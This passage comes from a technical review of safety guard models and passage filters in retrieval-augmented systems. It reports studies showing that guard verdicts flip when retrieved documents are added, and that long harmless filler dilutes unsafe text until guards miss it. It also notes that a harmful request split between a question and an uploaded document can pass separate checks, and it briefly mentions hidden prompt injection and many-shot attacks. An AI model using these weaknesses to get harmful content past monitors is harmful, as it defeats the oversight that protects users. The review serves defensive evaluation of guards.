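The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Maskey and colleagues tuned the settings on part of the test set, which tends to make results look better than they would on new questions. Their judge also counted any direct answer as a success, however inaccurate. After steering, Llama refused so few questions that, again assuming an equal share for each pattern, it must have answered nearly four in five of the questions that came with only harmful passages. To answer those, it either used its own knowledge, against the instruction, or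 drew on the harmful text.

### Losing a passage that someone needed

Suppose that a filter wrongly flags each harmless passage with probability *f*, and that the retriever returns *k* harmless passages. If the errors are independent, the chance of removing at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^k

| False alarm rate per passage | 3 passages | 5 passages | 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
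| 5% | 14.3% | 22.6% | 40.1% |
| 18.8% | 46.5% | 64.7% | 87.5% |

The 18.8% comes from the audit by Nawal and colleagues, in which Llama Guard 3 flagged that share of web pages arguing against a harmful act. Good sources in medicine, law and security often resemble such pages. A poisoning guideline gives the toxic dose, a criminal statute describes the offence, and a security advisory explains the flaw to be fixed. RAGRefuse measures how often a model refuses in these fields, not how often a filter removes their sources, so a hospital or a law firm would have to measure *f* on its own documents.

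The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the passages retrieved for one question usually share a subject and much of their vocabulary. The table therefore probably overstates the chance of losing at least one passage, but losing all of them is more likely than it would be if errors were independent. With a false alarm rate of 18.8%, independent errors would remove all five passages for about one question in 4,000. If the filter always treated the five alike, it would remove them all for nearly one question in five.

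Removing one passage does not lose the answer if another passage also contains it. If only one passage contains the answer, the chance of losing it is *f*, however many others there are. If two contain it and the errors are independent, the chance falls to *f*². *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced two of five good passages with ones that ranked highly but lacked the answer. Among the questions the model answered, the share of exactly correct answers fell slightly, from 56.9% to 54.9%. However, the remaining passages still contained an answer to every question, which a filter can't guarantee.

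Larger losses appear when few passages remain. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested models on questions about the video game Minecraft, most of which the models could not answer from memory. They gave eight models different numbers of passages, and the average accuracy was:

| Passages | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 64% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

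Reducing the number of passages from five to three lowered the score by about two points, while reducing it from five to one lowered the score by almost 16. The smaller sets kept the highest-ranked passages. A filter might remove the best passage and keep the worst, so it could lower the score more.

### When filtering helps people with harmless questions

These figures allow a rough comparison of the refusals a filter prevents with the answers it loses. Let *c* be the share of benign questions that retrieve a harmful passage, *r* the chance that the harmful passage causes a refusal, and *u* the share of harmful passages that the filter catches. Filtering then restores the answers to about c × r × u of benign questions. If only one passage contains the answer to each question, filtering also loses the answers to about *f* of them. On balance it helps when

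c > f / (r × u)

If *r* is 67%, the upper limit from RAGRefuse, a filter with a 1% false alarm rate that catches 40% of harmful passages, like the better classifier in *Reasoning's Razor*, helps when more than about 4% of benign questions retrieve a harmful passage. With Llama Guard 3's figures for web pages on harmful subjects (*f* = 18.8%, *u* = 39.4%), the threshold rises to about 71%.

Few collections are likely to contain that much harmful text. The threshold would be lower if several passages repeated the answer, and higher if harmful passages caused fewer refusals than in RAGRefuse. Still, for people with harmless questions on sensitive subjects, a filter like this probably loses more answers than it restores, so the reason to use one would have to be the harmful answers it prevents.

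### What to give the model after removing a passage

After a filter removes a passage, the remaining ones may not answer the question. The model's response then depends heavily on whether the prompt allows it to use its own knowledge.

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on facts about well-known people and places. When the prompt included passages, it told the model to answer only from them and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". Fasolino ran the model 147 times in each condition:

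| What the model received | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |
| No passages | 83.7% | 0% |

The model had the knowledge to answer most of the questions, but it never used it when the passages were irrelevant. Even ordinary retrieval sometimes kept it from answering. For example, the model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Kaepernick's team when it had no passages, but replied "Not enough information" when given the retrieved ones.

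The experiment used one small model and only 37 different questions. The prompt without passages also told the model to answer from its own knowledge, so the instruction changed along with the passages. The 100% figure therefore shows how completely this model followed a strict instruction, and other models may follow it less.

A filter usually leaves passages on roughly the right subject. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar situation with passages that resembled the question but did not help answer it. Given ten of them, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 35.5% of the questions that it should have been able to answer from its own knowledge. It refused none of these questions when it had no passages or when one of the ten was useful. A filter therefore does the most damage when it removes the last useful passage.

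In that test, the model also gave more wrong answers to questions it should have been able to answer. The rate rose from 22% without passages to 50% with the ten unhelpful ones.

Researchers had noticed well before these studies that irrelevant text can make models' answers worse. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues found in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) that a random passage lowered Llama-2-13B's scores by more than 10 points on average across five sets of questions. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that six models in a 2024 study disregarded an answer they knew in over 60% of cases when given an unrelated passage.

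Yoran and colleagues also tested a remedy that filtered by relevance instead of harm. Their system answered each question twice, once with the retrieved passage and once without. A small classifier checked whether the passage supported the first answer, and if it didn't, the system used the second. This stopped retrieval from making results worse but lost some of the gains from useful passages. Yoran and colleagues examined cases in which the classifier had rejected a passage that led to a correct answer, and in about half of them the passage did support the answer.

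Another option is to keep the remaining passages and let the model add what it knows. Thakur and colleagues tested this on Minecraft questions, giving each model only the top passage. Models told to use only that passage declined 33–78% of the answerable questions, compared with 5–19% when they could also use their own knowledge. The top passage was the one the question had been written from in only 46% of cases, so many of the refusals were correct under the passage-only instruction.

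Training a model to rely on its documents can have a similar effect. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, which was trained to decline whenever the documents lack the answer. It attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy was 22.7%, compared with 49.1% for the model it started from. Filtering would probably hurt such a model more than most.

Letting a model use its own knowledge also gives it more opportunity to invent answers. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that when the passages lacked enough information, models often answered wrongly instead of declining. In a medical or legal service, a wrong answer may do more damage than an unnecessary "I don't know".

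The system could also search again to replace what it removed, but the extra text does not always help. When Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of retrieval, average accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. On questions that neither the passages nor the models' knowledge could answer, the share of responses that stated this fell from 56.4% to 46.4%. After one search, one model correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After further searches, it found a page about the Magma Cube and described that instead.

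For well-known facts, answering without the retrieved passages looks like the better fallback. It avoids the refusals that irrelevant text causes, and it may also be safer, since even safe passages made most models more harmful in An and colleagues' experiment. But it is hard to tell when the model can answer correctly without them. Zhou and colleagues estimated this from how much the model's answers varied when they sampled it repeatedly, with and without passages. For an untuned model given ten unhelpful passages, their method reduced over-refusal to 28.2%, compared with 77.0% for a simpler uncertainty threshold. They sampled 16 answers at a time, which would take a lot of computation in a live system.

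No fallback can recover a fact that exists only in the removed passage, such as a dose in a hospital's own guideline. In that case the system should tell the user that it withheld a source. A reply of "not enough information" could lead a nurse to think that the guideline gives no dose.

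## Guard models that see retrieved documents

A developer can leave retrieved passages in place and use a guard model to decide whether the system should answer. An input guard runs before the language model answers, and an output guard checks the finished answer. The developer can give an input guard either the user's question alone or the full prompt, which includes the passages. An output guard normally receives the question and the answer, but the developer can replace the question with the full prompt.

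In tests, giving guard models the full prompt, including retrieved documents, made them less reliable, even though they then had the same information as the model they protect. Harmless encyclopaedia text was enough to change their verdicts, and when the question was harmful, most of the changes were for the worse.

### Measuring changed verdicts

*RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards. Three were Meta's Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, which have 8 to 12 billion parameters. The other two were OpenAI's general-purpose open models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which the researchers used as guards by giving them Llama Guard's classification prompt. They collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks and, like An and colleagues, used BM25 to retrieve five Wikipedia passages for each.

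Their measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the guard's verdict changes when the passages are added to what it reads. If g is the guard, x the question and x_RAG the same question with its passages, an input verdict flips when

g(x) ≠ g(x_RAG)

and an output verdict on an answer y flips when

g(x, y) ≠ g(x_RAG, y)

Eight language models wrote the 54,179 answers with the passages in their prompts. Both sides of the comparison use the same answer, so any difference in the verdict must come from the documents.

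A developer can compute the flip rate without knowing the correct verdicts, so it is easy to measure on a company's own traffic. It does not measure accuracy, because a guard that labels everything safe never flips. Every question in the main test was harmful, so an input guard's flip from unsafe to safe was an error and the reverse was a correction. For output guards, She and colleagues labelled a sample by hand.

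### Input verdicts

Adding the passages flipped 10.9% of input verdicts on average, and 72% of the flips went from right to wrong. Flip rates ranged from about 3% to 24%. Llama Guard 4, the newest of Meta's three Llama Guard models, had the highest rate, while Llama Guard 3 had the lowest of the three. Both GPT-oss models had lower rates than any Llama Guard, although OpenAI did not build them as guards.

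The share of harmful questions that the guards missed rose by 7.3 points on average. That rise is the difference between newly missed and newly caught questions, and the flip rate is their sum. With the passages added, the guards therefore newly missed about 9.1% of the harmful questions and newly caught about 1.8%, so roughly 83% of all flips were errors. The 72% is presumably the average of the five guards' individual error shares. If so, the guards that flipped most were also wrong in a larger share of their flips.

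### Output verdicts

The guards' verdicts on outputs flipped in 8.4% of cases on average, with a range of 5% to 15%. The researchers labelled 30 flips per guard on answers to harmful questions, 150 in total, and found that 64% were wrong. They also labelled ten flips per guard on answers to benign questions.

| Guard | Wrong flips, harmful questions | Wrong flips, benign questions |
|---|---|---|
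| Llama Guard 2 | 57% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 33% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 80% | 70% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 73% | 40% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 77% | 30% |

The samples are small, especially for benign questions, where one changed verdict moves the result by ten points. But the gap between Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 on harmful questions is too large to be due to chance. For Llama Guard 3, adding the documents corrected more verdicts than it made wrong.

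A guard that is steady on inputs may not be steady on outputs. GPT-oss-20B was the second steadiest input guard but the least steady output guard, with a flip rate of about 15%. Llama Guard 4 was the least steady input guard but the steadiest Llama Guard on outputs. Output flip rates also depended on which model wrote the answers. Llama Guard 2 and 4 had their lowest flip rates on Gemma-7B's answers, while GPT-oss-20B had its highest, so a developer who changes the answering model should test the guard again.

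If 64% of all output flips are errors, the documents change about 5.4% of verdicts from right to wrong and 3.0% from wrong to right, lowering accuracy by 2.4 points. The choice of guard can matter at least as much. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured agreement between each pair of the three guards that judged their RAG answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Given how often each guard flagged an answer, these scores imply that two guards disagreed on roughly 10–16% of answers. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, flagged 4.2% of the answers about cyber-attacks, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 24.0%.

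### What it takes to change a verdict

Most of the changes in guard verdicts occur with just one retrieved passage. With GPT-oss-20B as the output guard, a single passage flipped 12.4% of verdicts, and eight passages flipped 15.5%, the highest rate at any number tried. For the other output guards, extra passages added only 0.7 to 1.5 points. Among the five input guards, Llama Guard 4 was the most sensitive to the number of passages, and three were barely affected by it. Retrieving fewer passages would therefore not solve the problem. Guards also lose accuracy on much longer inputs. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) found that one type of guard performed close to chance above 1,000 tokens.

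Irrelevant passages also cause flips. When She and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with random Wikipedia text, the flip rate fell by 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the five output guards. Three input guards also flipped less, but Llama Guard 4 flipped more and Llama Guard 2 slightly more. By contrast, Nawal and colleagues found that an off-topic page had almost no effect on the models that answer the questions. Guards seem to react to the presence of other text, and its subject makes only a modest difference.

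Changing the retriever had a similarly limited effect. She et al. tried Contriever, which matches passages to questions by learned representations of meaning instead of shared words. It lowered the flip rate for all five input guards and four of the five output guards, but many flips remained, and the pattern across different numbers of passages was the same.

Some of this instability is unrelated to retrieval. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guard models on texts that had been reworded without changing their meaning. Llama Guard 3 8B reversed 50% of its confident "unsafe" verdicts but only 0.25% of its confident "safe" ones, and the other five guards showed the same imbalance. A round figure like 50% suggests that few texts were in the unsafe group, so the exact rates may mean little. Still, "unsafe" verdicts seem easier to reverse than "safe" ones, and almost any change to the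 input might reverse them.

### Benign questions

She and colleagues also tested the effect of documents on 1,569 benign questions from XSTest and OR-Bench, two benchmarks of harmless questions that models tend to refuse. Adding documents flipped about 14% of input verdicts. Most of these flips removed a false alarm. This time only a third were wrong on average, though the share ranged from 10% to 57% by guard.

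Harmless text seems to push input guards towards "safe" regardless of the question, so they wrongly flag fewer innocent questions but miss more harmful ones. She et al. suggest that the guards may associate informational text with safe content, or that the added complexity may make them uncertain, in which case they default to "safe".

Besides causing this push, the documents add noise, since a third of the flips on benign questions were new false alarms. Without that noise, showing the guard the documents would amount to raising its threshold, which a developer can do directly and more predictably.

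For output guards, most verdict flips may be noise. Of the 50 labelled flips on answers to benign questions, 62% were wrong, almost the same share as for harmful questions. Across all 200 labelled flips, 46.5% went from safe to unsafe, so flips in the two directions were nearly equally common.

### More reasoning and a better prompt

She and colleagues tried two remedies. They first raised GPT-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high, so that it wrote out more reasoning before its verdict. The flip rate fell by about 0.5 points for input verdicts and 1.5 points for output verdicts. The share of input flips that were wrong also fell but stayed above half, and the guard still missed more harmful questions with the documents than without them.

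These gains are small for a guard that has to run on every request, since longer reasoning adds delay and cost. GPT-oss-20B did worse. At high reasoning effort, it ran out of tokens before giving a verdict in around 20% of cases, and She and colleagues left it out of the results. A live system would have to block the requests that got no verdict or let them through unchecked.

The other remedy was a new prompt, which said that the user's message might contain retrieved documents and instructed the guard to ignore them and judge only the request, or only the answer. Flips became less frequent for three of the five input guards and all five output guards, but for four of the five input guards, a larger share of the remaining flips were wrong. This can cancel the benefit. For example, if the flip rate falls from 10% to 9% while the wrong share rises from 72% to 80%, the guard makes as many new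 errors as before.

The new prompt also requires the guard to find the question inside a long text, although the application that assembled the text already has the question separately. The application could send the guard only the question, which would do what the instruction asks without relying on the guard to follow it.

Some systems can't do this as easily. A company may run its guard in a gateway that receives only finished prompts, or a user may paste an article and a question into the same message. The application can easily fix the gateway problem by marking where the question starts. Pasted text is harder to handle because the system has to work out which part is the request.

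### Judging the question and the passages separately

Retrieved documents cannot affect a guard that reads only the question. Such a guard can also start before retrieval finishes, so it may add no delay. Checking each passage separately, as a passage filter does, shows which part of the input is the problem. The system can then drop one bad passage and still answer, whereas if the whole prompt is labeled "unsafe", it has little choice but to refuse.

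A cautious developer might want both, and block a request if either the question alone or the full prompt looks unsafe. The averages from She and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what this would do, compared with checking only the question:

| Block when the guard flags | Harmful questions caught | False alarms on benign questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt | 7.3 points fewer | about 5 points fewer |
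| Either one | about 2 points more | about 5 points more |

On these questions, the extra check adds more false alarms than correct detections. The benign questions came from benchmarks built to provoke false alarms, so the check would probably add fewer of them in ordinary traffic. But few users ask harmful questions, so it would add few correct detections too.

The harmful questions in this test were openly harmful, so a guard could recognize them without documents. She et al. therefore treat every change of verdict as a failure of robustness. That standard is reasonable for ordinary Wikipedia text but wrong when a document changes what the question means. Suppose a user uploads a hospital's poisoning guideline and asks how much a 60-kilogram adult would have to take. The question names no substance, and the guideline is a legitimate clinical source. A guard that checked the question and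 the document separately would pass both, although together they may amount to a request for a lethal dose.

The same choice arises with AI agents, where a guard can read the proposed action alone or together with the situation. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) gave Llama Guard 4 only the action. It ran a judge built on Llama-3.3-70B in two versions, one with only the action and one with the full situation as well, and treated the second as an upper bound on what monitoring could achieve. That reasoning also applies to documents, because better judgment cannot help a guard that never receives the deciding information.

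Giving a guard model the retrieved documents may not be enough for it to catch harmful content. In the web-page test by Nawal and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer harmful pages when it read them with a neutral request than when it read them alone.

An output guard can catch some harmful content that separate input checks miss, because a lethal dose in the answer is visible whatever the question was. The guard should probably still read the question. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a benchmark in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) had Llama Guard 3 8B judge answers with and without the question. Without the question, the guard wrongly flagged fewer safe answers to harmful questions (1%, down from 4%), but it more often passed a harmful answer after recognizing the question as harmful (26%, up from 16%).

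Even when it was given the question, that guard misclassified over 99% of cases where an innocent question led to a harmful answer. Innocent questions with harmful answers are the pattern to expect when a document supplies the harm. The figure may overstate the problem, because Tasawong and colleagues counted culturally sensitive questions as safe and culturally sensitive answers as harmful.

### Guards built for more than a question and an answer

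Most guard models available in 2026 still take a question, an answer or both as input. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of safety in reasoning models, describes the main families. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for instance, was trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses.

IBM's Granite Guardian accepts retrieved documents in a separate field, and IBM says it used synthetic data to improve the model on retrieval tasks. But the built-in retrieval criteria concern quality, covering whether the documents are relevant and whether the answer is faithful to them and addresses the question. Ollama's description of version 4.1 lists the same criteria, separately from those for harm. An answer that accurately copies bomb-making instructions from a document would pass all the retrieval checks. Developers can write their own criterion, such as whether the answer is harmful given the documents, though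 IBM warns that custom criteria need testing.

The closest work to a guard trained on retrieved text is on detecting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model inside a document. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a small model tuned to read the question and the retrieved text together. Its test used 120 pairs in which the same sentence is malicious in one context and harmless in the other. The tuned model labelled both halves correctly in 75.0% of pairs, and the untuned model in 11.7%. Llama Guard 3 1B, which was not shown the context, did so in 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Training on the combined input evidently made a large difference on this task. A guard against harmful questions would need its own training examples, because detecting them is a different task.

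In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to produce such examples. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and presented each in several formats, including a prompt, a response, a longer conversation and the log of an agent using tools. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter guard to classify each version, to represent versions of the same case similarly, and to be less confident when its verdicts on them disagreed. On three benchmarks in unfamiliar formats, its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe cases it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, averaged 45 points higher than that of the model it started from. Its score on ordinary prompts and responses fell by only 0.35 points.

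None of the formats paired a question with retrieved passages. A developer could easily add one by retrieving passages for each existing question and keeping its label. Training on both versions would directly penalize the flips that She and colleagues measured. The data would also need cases in which a passage changes the correct label, or the guard could learn to ignore documents altogether. People would have to check the labels for those cases.

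A different design might build the separation into the model. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, which hides the text it is judging and scores how well it can reconstruct that text from the rest of the conversation. The score therefore applies to the judged text, and everything else serves only as context. Retrieved passages could be part of that context, with the question or the answer as the judged text. Researchers could test this idea by reusing the 6,795 questions and their passages and comparing the flip rates.

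## Guard models on long inputs

Five retrieved passages make a fairly short prompt, but a contract, chat history or agent log can run to tens of thousands of words. At that length, most guard models miss unsafe text that they would catch in a short input. The main cause is dilution, meaning that the unsafe text is too small a share of the input. Splitting the input and checking each piece separately recovers most of the lost detections, but each piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

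### The LongGuard test

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured the loss by placing short texts in harmless filler. They took safe and unsafe user prompts and model responses from 17 safety benchmarks and added English Wikipedia passages to each until the input reached one of eight lengths between 256 and 32,768 words. The text was at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. To keep the filler harmless, they first screened the passages with a group of guard models and discarded any that at least one model flagged. At each length, 2,200 inputs contained an unsafe text and 1,600 contained a safe one.

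They tested 13 guard models in 15 configurations, since two of the models have both a strict and a loose setting. Average unsafe recall fell from 73% at 256 words to 23% at 32,768, a drop of 50 points. Recall on safe texts, the share that the guards correctly passed, barely moved and even rose by 1.3 points. The results for seven of the configurations were:

| Guard | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | 32,768 words |
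|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% | 81% | 80% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 50% | 67% | 78% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% | 85% | 95% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 38% | 26% | 15% | 92% | 98% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% | 93% | 99% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% | 22% | 7% | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 0% | 84% | 57% |

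GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which OpenAI built on GPT-oss-20B, lost 15 points over the whole range, almost all of them after 4,096 words. Llama Guard 3 lost 52 points, more than half of them by 1,024 words.

Average recall on safe texts stayed steady, but the guards' verdicts changed. In 11 of the 15 configurations, recall on safe texts rose by 3 to 17 points because the guards labelled more texts safe, including harmful ones. At 32,768 words, ShieldGemma labelled every input safe. In the other four configurations, between 6.5% and 39.7% of the outputs at that length did not follow the required format, and Chen and colleagues counted each of these as a wrong verdict. A live system could block an input whenever the guard returns no usable verdict, which would turn some of WildGuard's misses into detections but would also block many safe documents.

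Other kinds of filler had a similar effect. On a smaller set of inputs, the unsafe recall of six guards fell by 41 points with real chat conversations as filler, 35 points with code and 33 points with Chinese Wikipedia.

### Dilution and length

Adding filler makes the input longer and also makes the unsafe text a smaller share of it. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set of inputs with no filler, in which copies of the unsafe text take up all the space. Averaged over the 13 models, with the two Qwen guards in their strict setting, unsafe recall was:

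| What fills the space | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| Copies of the unsafe text | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

Length alone therefore accounted for about 18 points of the drop, and the other 33 came with the filler. The shrinking share may not explain all 33, because repeating a text throughout the input also removes any effect of its position.

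The guards' recall depended a good deal on where the unsafe text appeared. In user prompts, they caught unsafe texts at either end more often than texts in the middle, by 7 points at 256 words and 31 points at 16,384 words. At 32,768 words, recall at the end dropped from 55% to 31%, and the end lost much of its advantage over the middle. In model responses, recall was highest for texts at the start at every length.

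A guard model is therefore fairly likely to catch a harmful question at the end of a RAG prompt, at least up to about 16,000 words. It is more likely to miss a harmful passage in the middle of the retrieved text, or harmful advice that follows a long harmless opening in a response.

General-purpose language models have the same weakness. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) asked models to pick out every harmful sentence in a long prompt. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the number of harmless ones grew.

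### Why one document seemed to be enough

She et al. found that a single retrieved passage causes most of the changes in guard models' verdicts, and that adding more passages causes few further changes. They concluded that context length is probably not the main reason guard models are unstable.

She et al. used at most ten passages of at least 1,000 characters each, so their prompts probably reached a few thousand words, while those in LongGuard reached 32,768.

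The starting points differ too. She and colleagues started from the question with no documents, and adding the first document reduces the question's share of the input the most. A 20-word question is 100% of the input on its own, 9% with one 200-word passage, and 1% with ten. The shortest inputs in LongGuard already contained filler, so the 50-point fall leaves out the effect of this first step. The control set gives an idea of the size of that effect. At 256 words, the share of unsafe texts the guards caught was 9 points lower with filler than with copies, which is close to the 7 points She and colleagues measured with five passages.

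The flip rate also counts corrections and new errors alike, so a guard can miss more and more harmful questions while its flip rate hardly changes. With one passage, 50% of Llama Guard 3's input flips were wrong, so errors and corrections cancelled out. With ten passages, 75% were wrong, a net loss equal to half of its flips. For Llama Guard 4, the share of wrong flips rose from 55% to 95%.

Studies disagree slightly on whether related or random text does more harm. She and colleagues found fewer flips with random passages than with relevant ones for most output guards. Chen and colleagues found that filler on the same subject as the unsafe text lowered unsafe recall by 2 to 4 points less than random filler did. They suggest that related text keeps the risky subject active in the guard. Both effects are too small to matter much when choosing a guard.

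### From attention to the verdict

All these guards are transformers, which use many attention heads to combine information from different parts of a text. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every token it can draw on. These weights add up to one, so the average weight falls as the number of tokens grows.

Chen and colleagues measured the total attention that the last token before the verdict gave to the unsafe text, the filler and the guard's own instructions in six guards. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention on the unsafe text fell by a factor of 3 to 5. This drop was far smaller than the 128-fold growth of the input, so the guards still gave an unsafe word much more weight than a word of filler. But there was so much filler that its combined weight kept growing. When copies of the unsafe text replaced the filler, attention on the unsafe text rose slightly.

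The next step is the score from which the guard takes its verdict:

margin = ℓ(unsafe) − ℓ(safe)

Here ℓ is the number the model assigns to each verdict word, and a positive margin means "unsafe". With filler, the margins of all six guards shifted towards "safe" at 32,768 words, and several guards had many margins below zero. The margins did not shift consistently with copies.

Chen and colleagues found that, across the 48 combinations of guard and length, less attention was associated with a smaller margin (partial correlation 0.65) and a smaller margin with lower recall (0.83), even after controlling for length. They also intervened directly, because correlations can't establish a cause.

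On inputs of 8,192 words or more, hiding the filler from the guards raised unsafe recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. Hiding the unsafe text instead, and leaving an equal amount of filler visible, lowered it to 24.0%. Removing text therefore helps only if the unsafe part remains. Oddly, the guards still flagged about a quarter of the inputs when the unsafe text was hidden, so some of the flags raised when the filler was hidden may also have had little to do with the unsafe text.

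In the second intervention, Chen and colleagues strengthened the attention heads that pick out unsafe text. The top 5% of heads account for 28% to 52% of all attention on that text. Multiplying their attention to it by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had no effect. This supports the explanation, but 6.4 points is a small part of the loss, so weak attention in these heads cannot account for most of it.

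### Splitting, sharpening and routing

Chunked detection raises the unsafe text's share of what the guard reads:

1. Split the input into pieces of W words. An input of L words gives N = ⌈L / W⌉ pieces.
2. Run the guard on each piece separately.
3. Flag the whole input if the guard flags any piece.

Chen and colleagues tried splitting inputs into pieces of 64, 128, 256 and 512 words. On 32,768-word inputs, splitting raised the average F1 score of six guard models from 40 to between 76 and 78, so the exact piece size made little difference. On 256-word inputs, splitting lowered the scores slightly.

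The second remedy, attention-head sharpening, leaves the input whole and changes the guard. A head normally computes its weights by dividing each token's score by a constant and applying softmax, a function that turns scores into weights that add up to one. Sharpening also divides the scores by a temperature τ below 1:

A_ij = softmax_j( q_i · k_j / (τ √d_k) )

A_ij is the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, q_i and k_j are the vectors that the head compares, and d_k is their dimension. A lower τ increases the existing differences between weights. At τ = 0.5, for example, a token that had 3 times the weight of another now has 9 times. The method needs no information about where the unsafe text is, because it relies on the selected heads already giving that text more weight.

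The heads to sharpen have to be chosen in advance. Chen and colleagues ranked heads by comparing each one's attention per token on the unsafe text with that on the filler, and kept those that ranked high at every length. They tried the top 1%, 5% and 10% of heads with four temperatures. The top 10% with τ = 0.5 worked best at most lengths, but at 32,768 words it raised the F1 score only to 56, far below the score for chunked detection. Sharpening also requires access to the model's internals, so developers can't use it on guards they can reach only through an API.

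Since the best setting varies with length, Chen and colleagues added a routing step. Using part of their test set, they recorded the best setting for each guard at each of the eight lengths, separately for prompts and responses. "Change nothing" was one of the options. In use, the system then works as follows:

1. Run the guard on the whole input. If the verdict is "unsafe", stop and flag it.
2. Look up the setting for the input's length and type.
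3. If the table says to change nothing, keep the first verdict. Otherwise run the guard again with chunking or sharpening, and use the new verdict.

Over five test sets, the six guards averaged 61.8 on their own, 82.2 with one fixed chunk size for each guard, and 83.6 with full routing. Most of the gain came from chunking, so a developer who wants a simpler system can skip routing and lose little.

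### Gains and costs

The five test sets were a held-out part of the LongGuard set, two collections of long-input attacks, and two collections of model responses that Chen and colleagues had lengthened with Wikipedia text. One attack set used many-shot prompts, and the other hid a harmful instruction in harmless text. The scores are F1, except for the attack sets, which contain no safe texts and therefore measure only unsafe recall. With routing, the average gains over the five sets were:

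| Guard | Chunked detection | Head sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| PolyGuard-7B | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Average | +21.8 | +12.6 |

The attack sets did not inflate the averages, even though a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on them. Without these sets, the average gain is 22.1 points for chunking and 15.5 for sharpening.

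Most of YuFeng-XGuard's 22.7-point gain from chunking came from fixing a failure that has little to do with dilution. On the many-shot prompts, 88% of its outputs were unusable because it continued the pattern of the examples instead of giving a verdict. Chunking raised its score on those prompts from 10.6% to 100%, which accounts for nearly 18 points of the gain.

PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard gained almost nothing because they already did well on most of the sets. PolyGuard also flags about a third of safe texts even at 256 words, and judging more pieces makes this worse.

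Chunked detection processed 1.4 times as many tokens as a single run of the guard on 256-word inputs and 2.9 times as many on 32,768-word inputs. Sharpening processed 1.5 to 1.8 times as many. Chunking can more than double the token count because every piece includes the guard's instructions again. The ratios for both methods would probably be somewhat higher in ordinary traffic, where fewer inputs are unsafe and so fewer stop after the first step. Waiting time need not increase by the same ratio, since a system can check the pieces in parallel.

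### False alarms across many pieces

When a guard model checks a long input in pieces, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of pieces. A 32,768-word input split into 256-word pieces has 128 of them. If errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per piece gives about 12% per input, and a rate of 1% gives about 72%. To keep the rate per input at 1%, the guard could wrongly flag only about one piece in 12,700. Few guards have a false alarm rate that low, and a threshold strict enough to achieve it would also miss much of the unsafe text.

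Chen and colleagues measured the real growth. With pieces of 256 words, the six guards wrongly flagged this share of the safe inputs:

| Length in words | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
| False alarms | 14.2% | 20.8% | 27.8% | 39.1% | 45.4% |

The false alarm rate grows more slowly than it would if errors were independent. The rise from one piece to four implies a false alarm on about 2.6% of added pieces, and at that rate the guards would have flagged about 97% of safe inputs with 128 pieces. Errors on pieces of the same document probably often occur together, and averaging over six guards also flattens the curve. But the filler was unusually clean because guard models had already checked every passage, so false alarms could rise faster on ordinary documents. Smaller pieces also increase the rate, which reached 75% with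 64-word pieces on the longest inputs.

Routing avoids the worst settings, but the loss is still considerable. The share of safe texts that the six guards correctly passed was:

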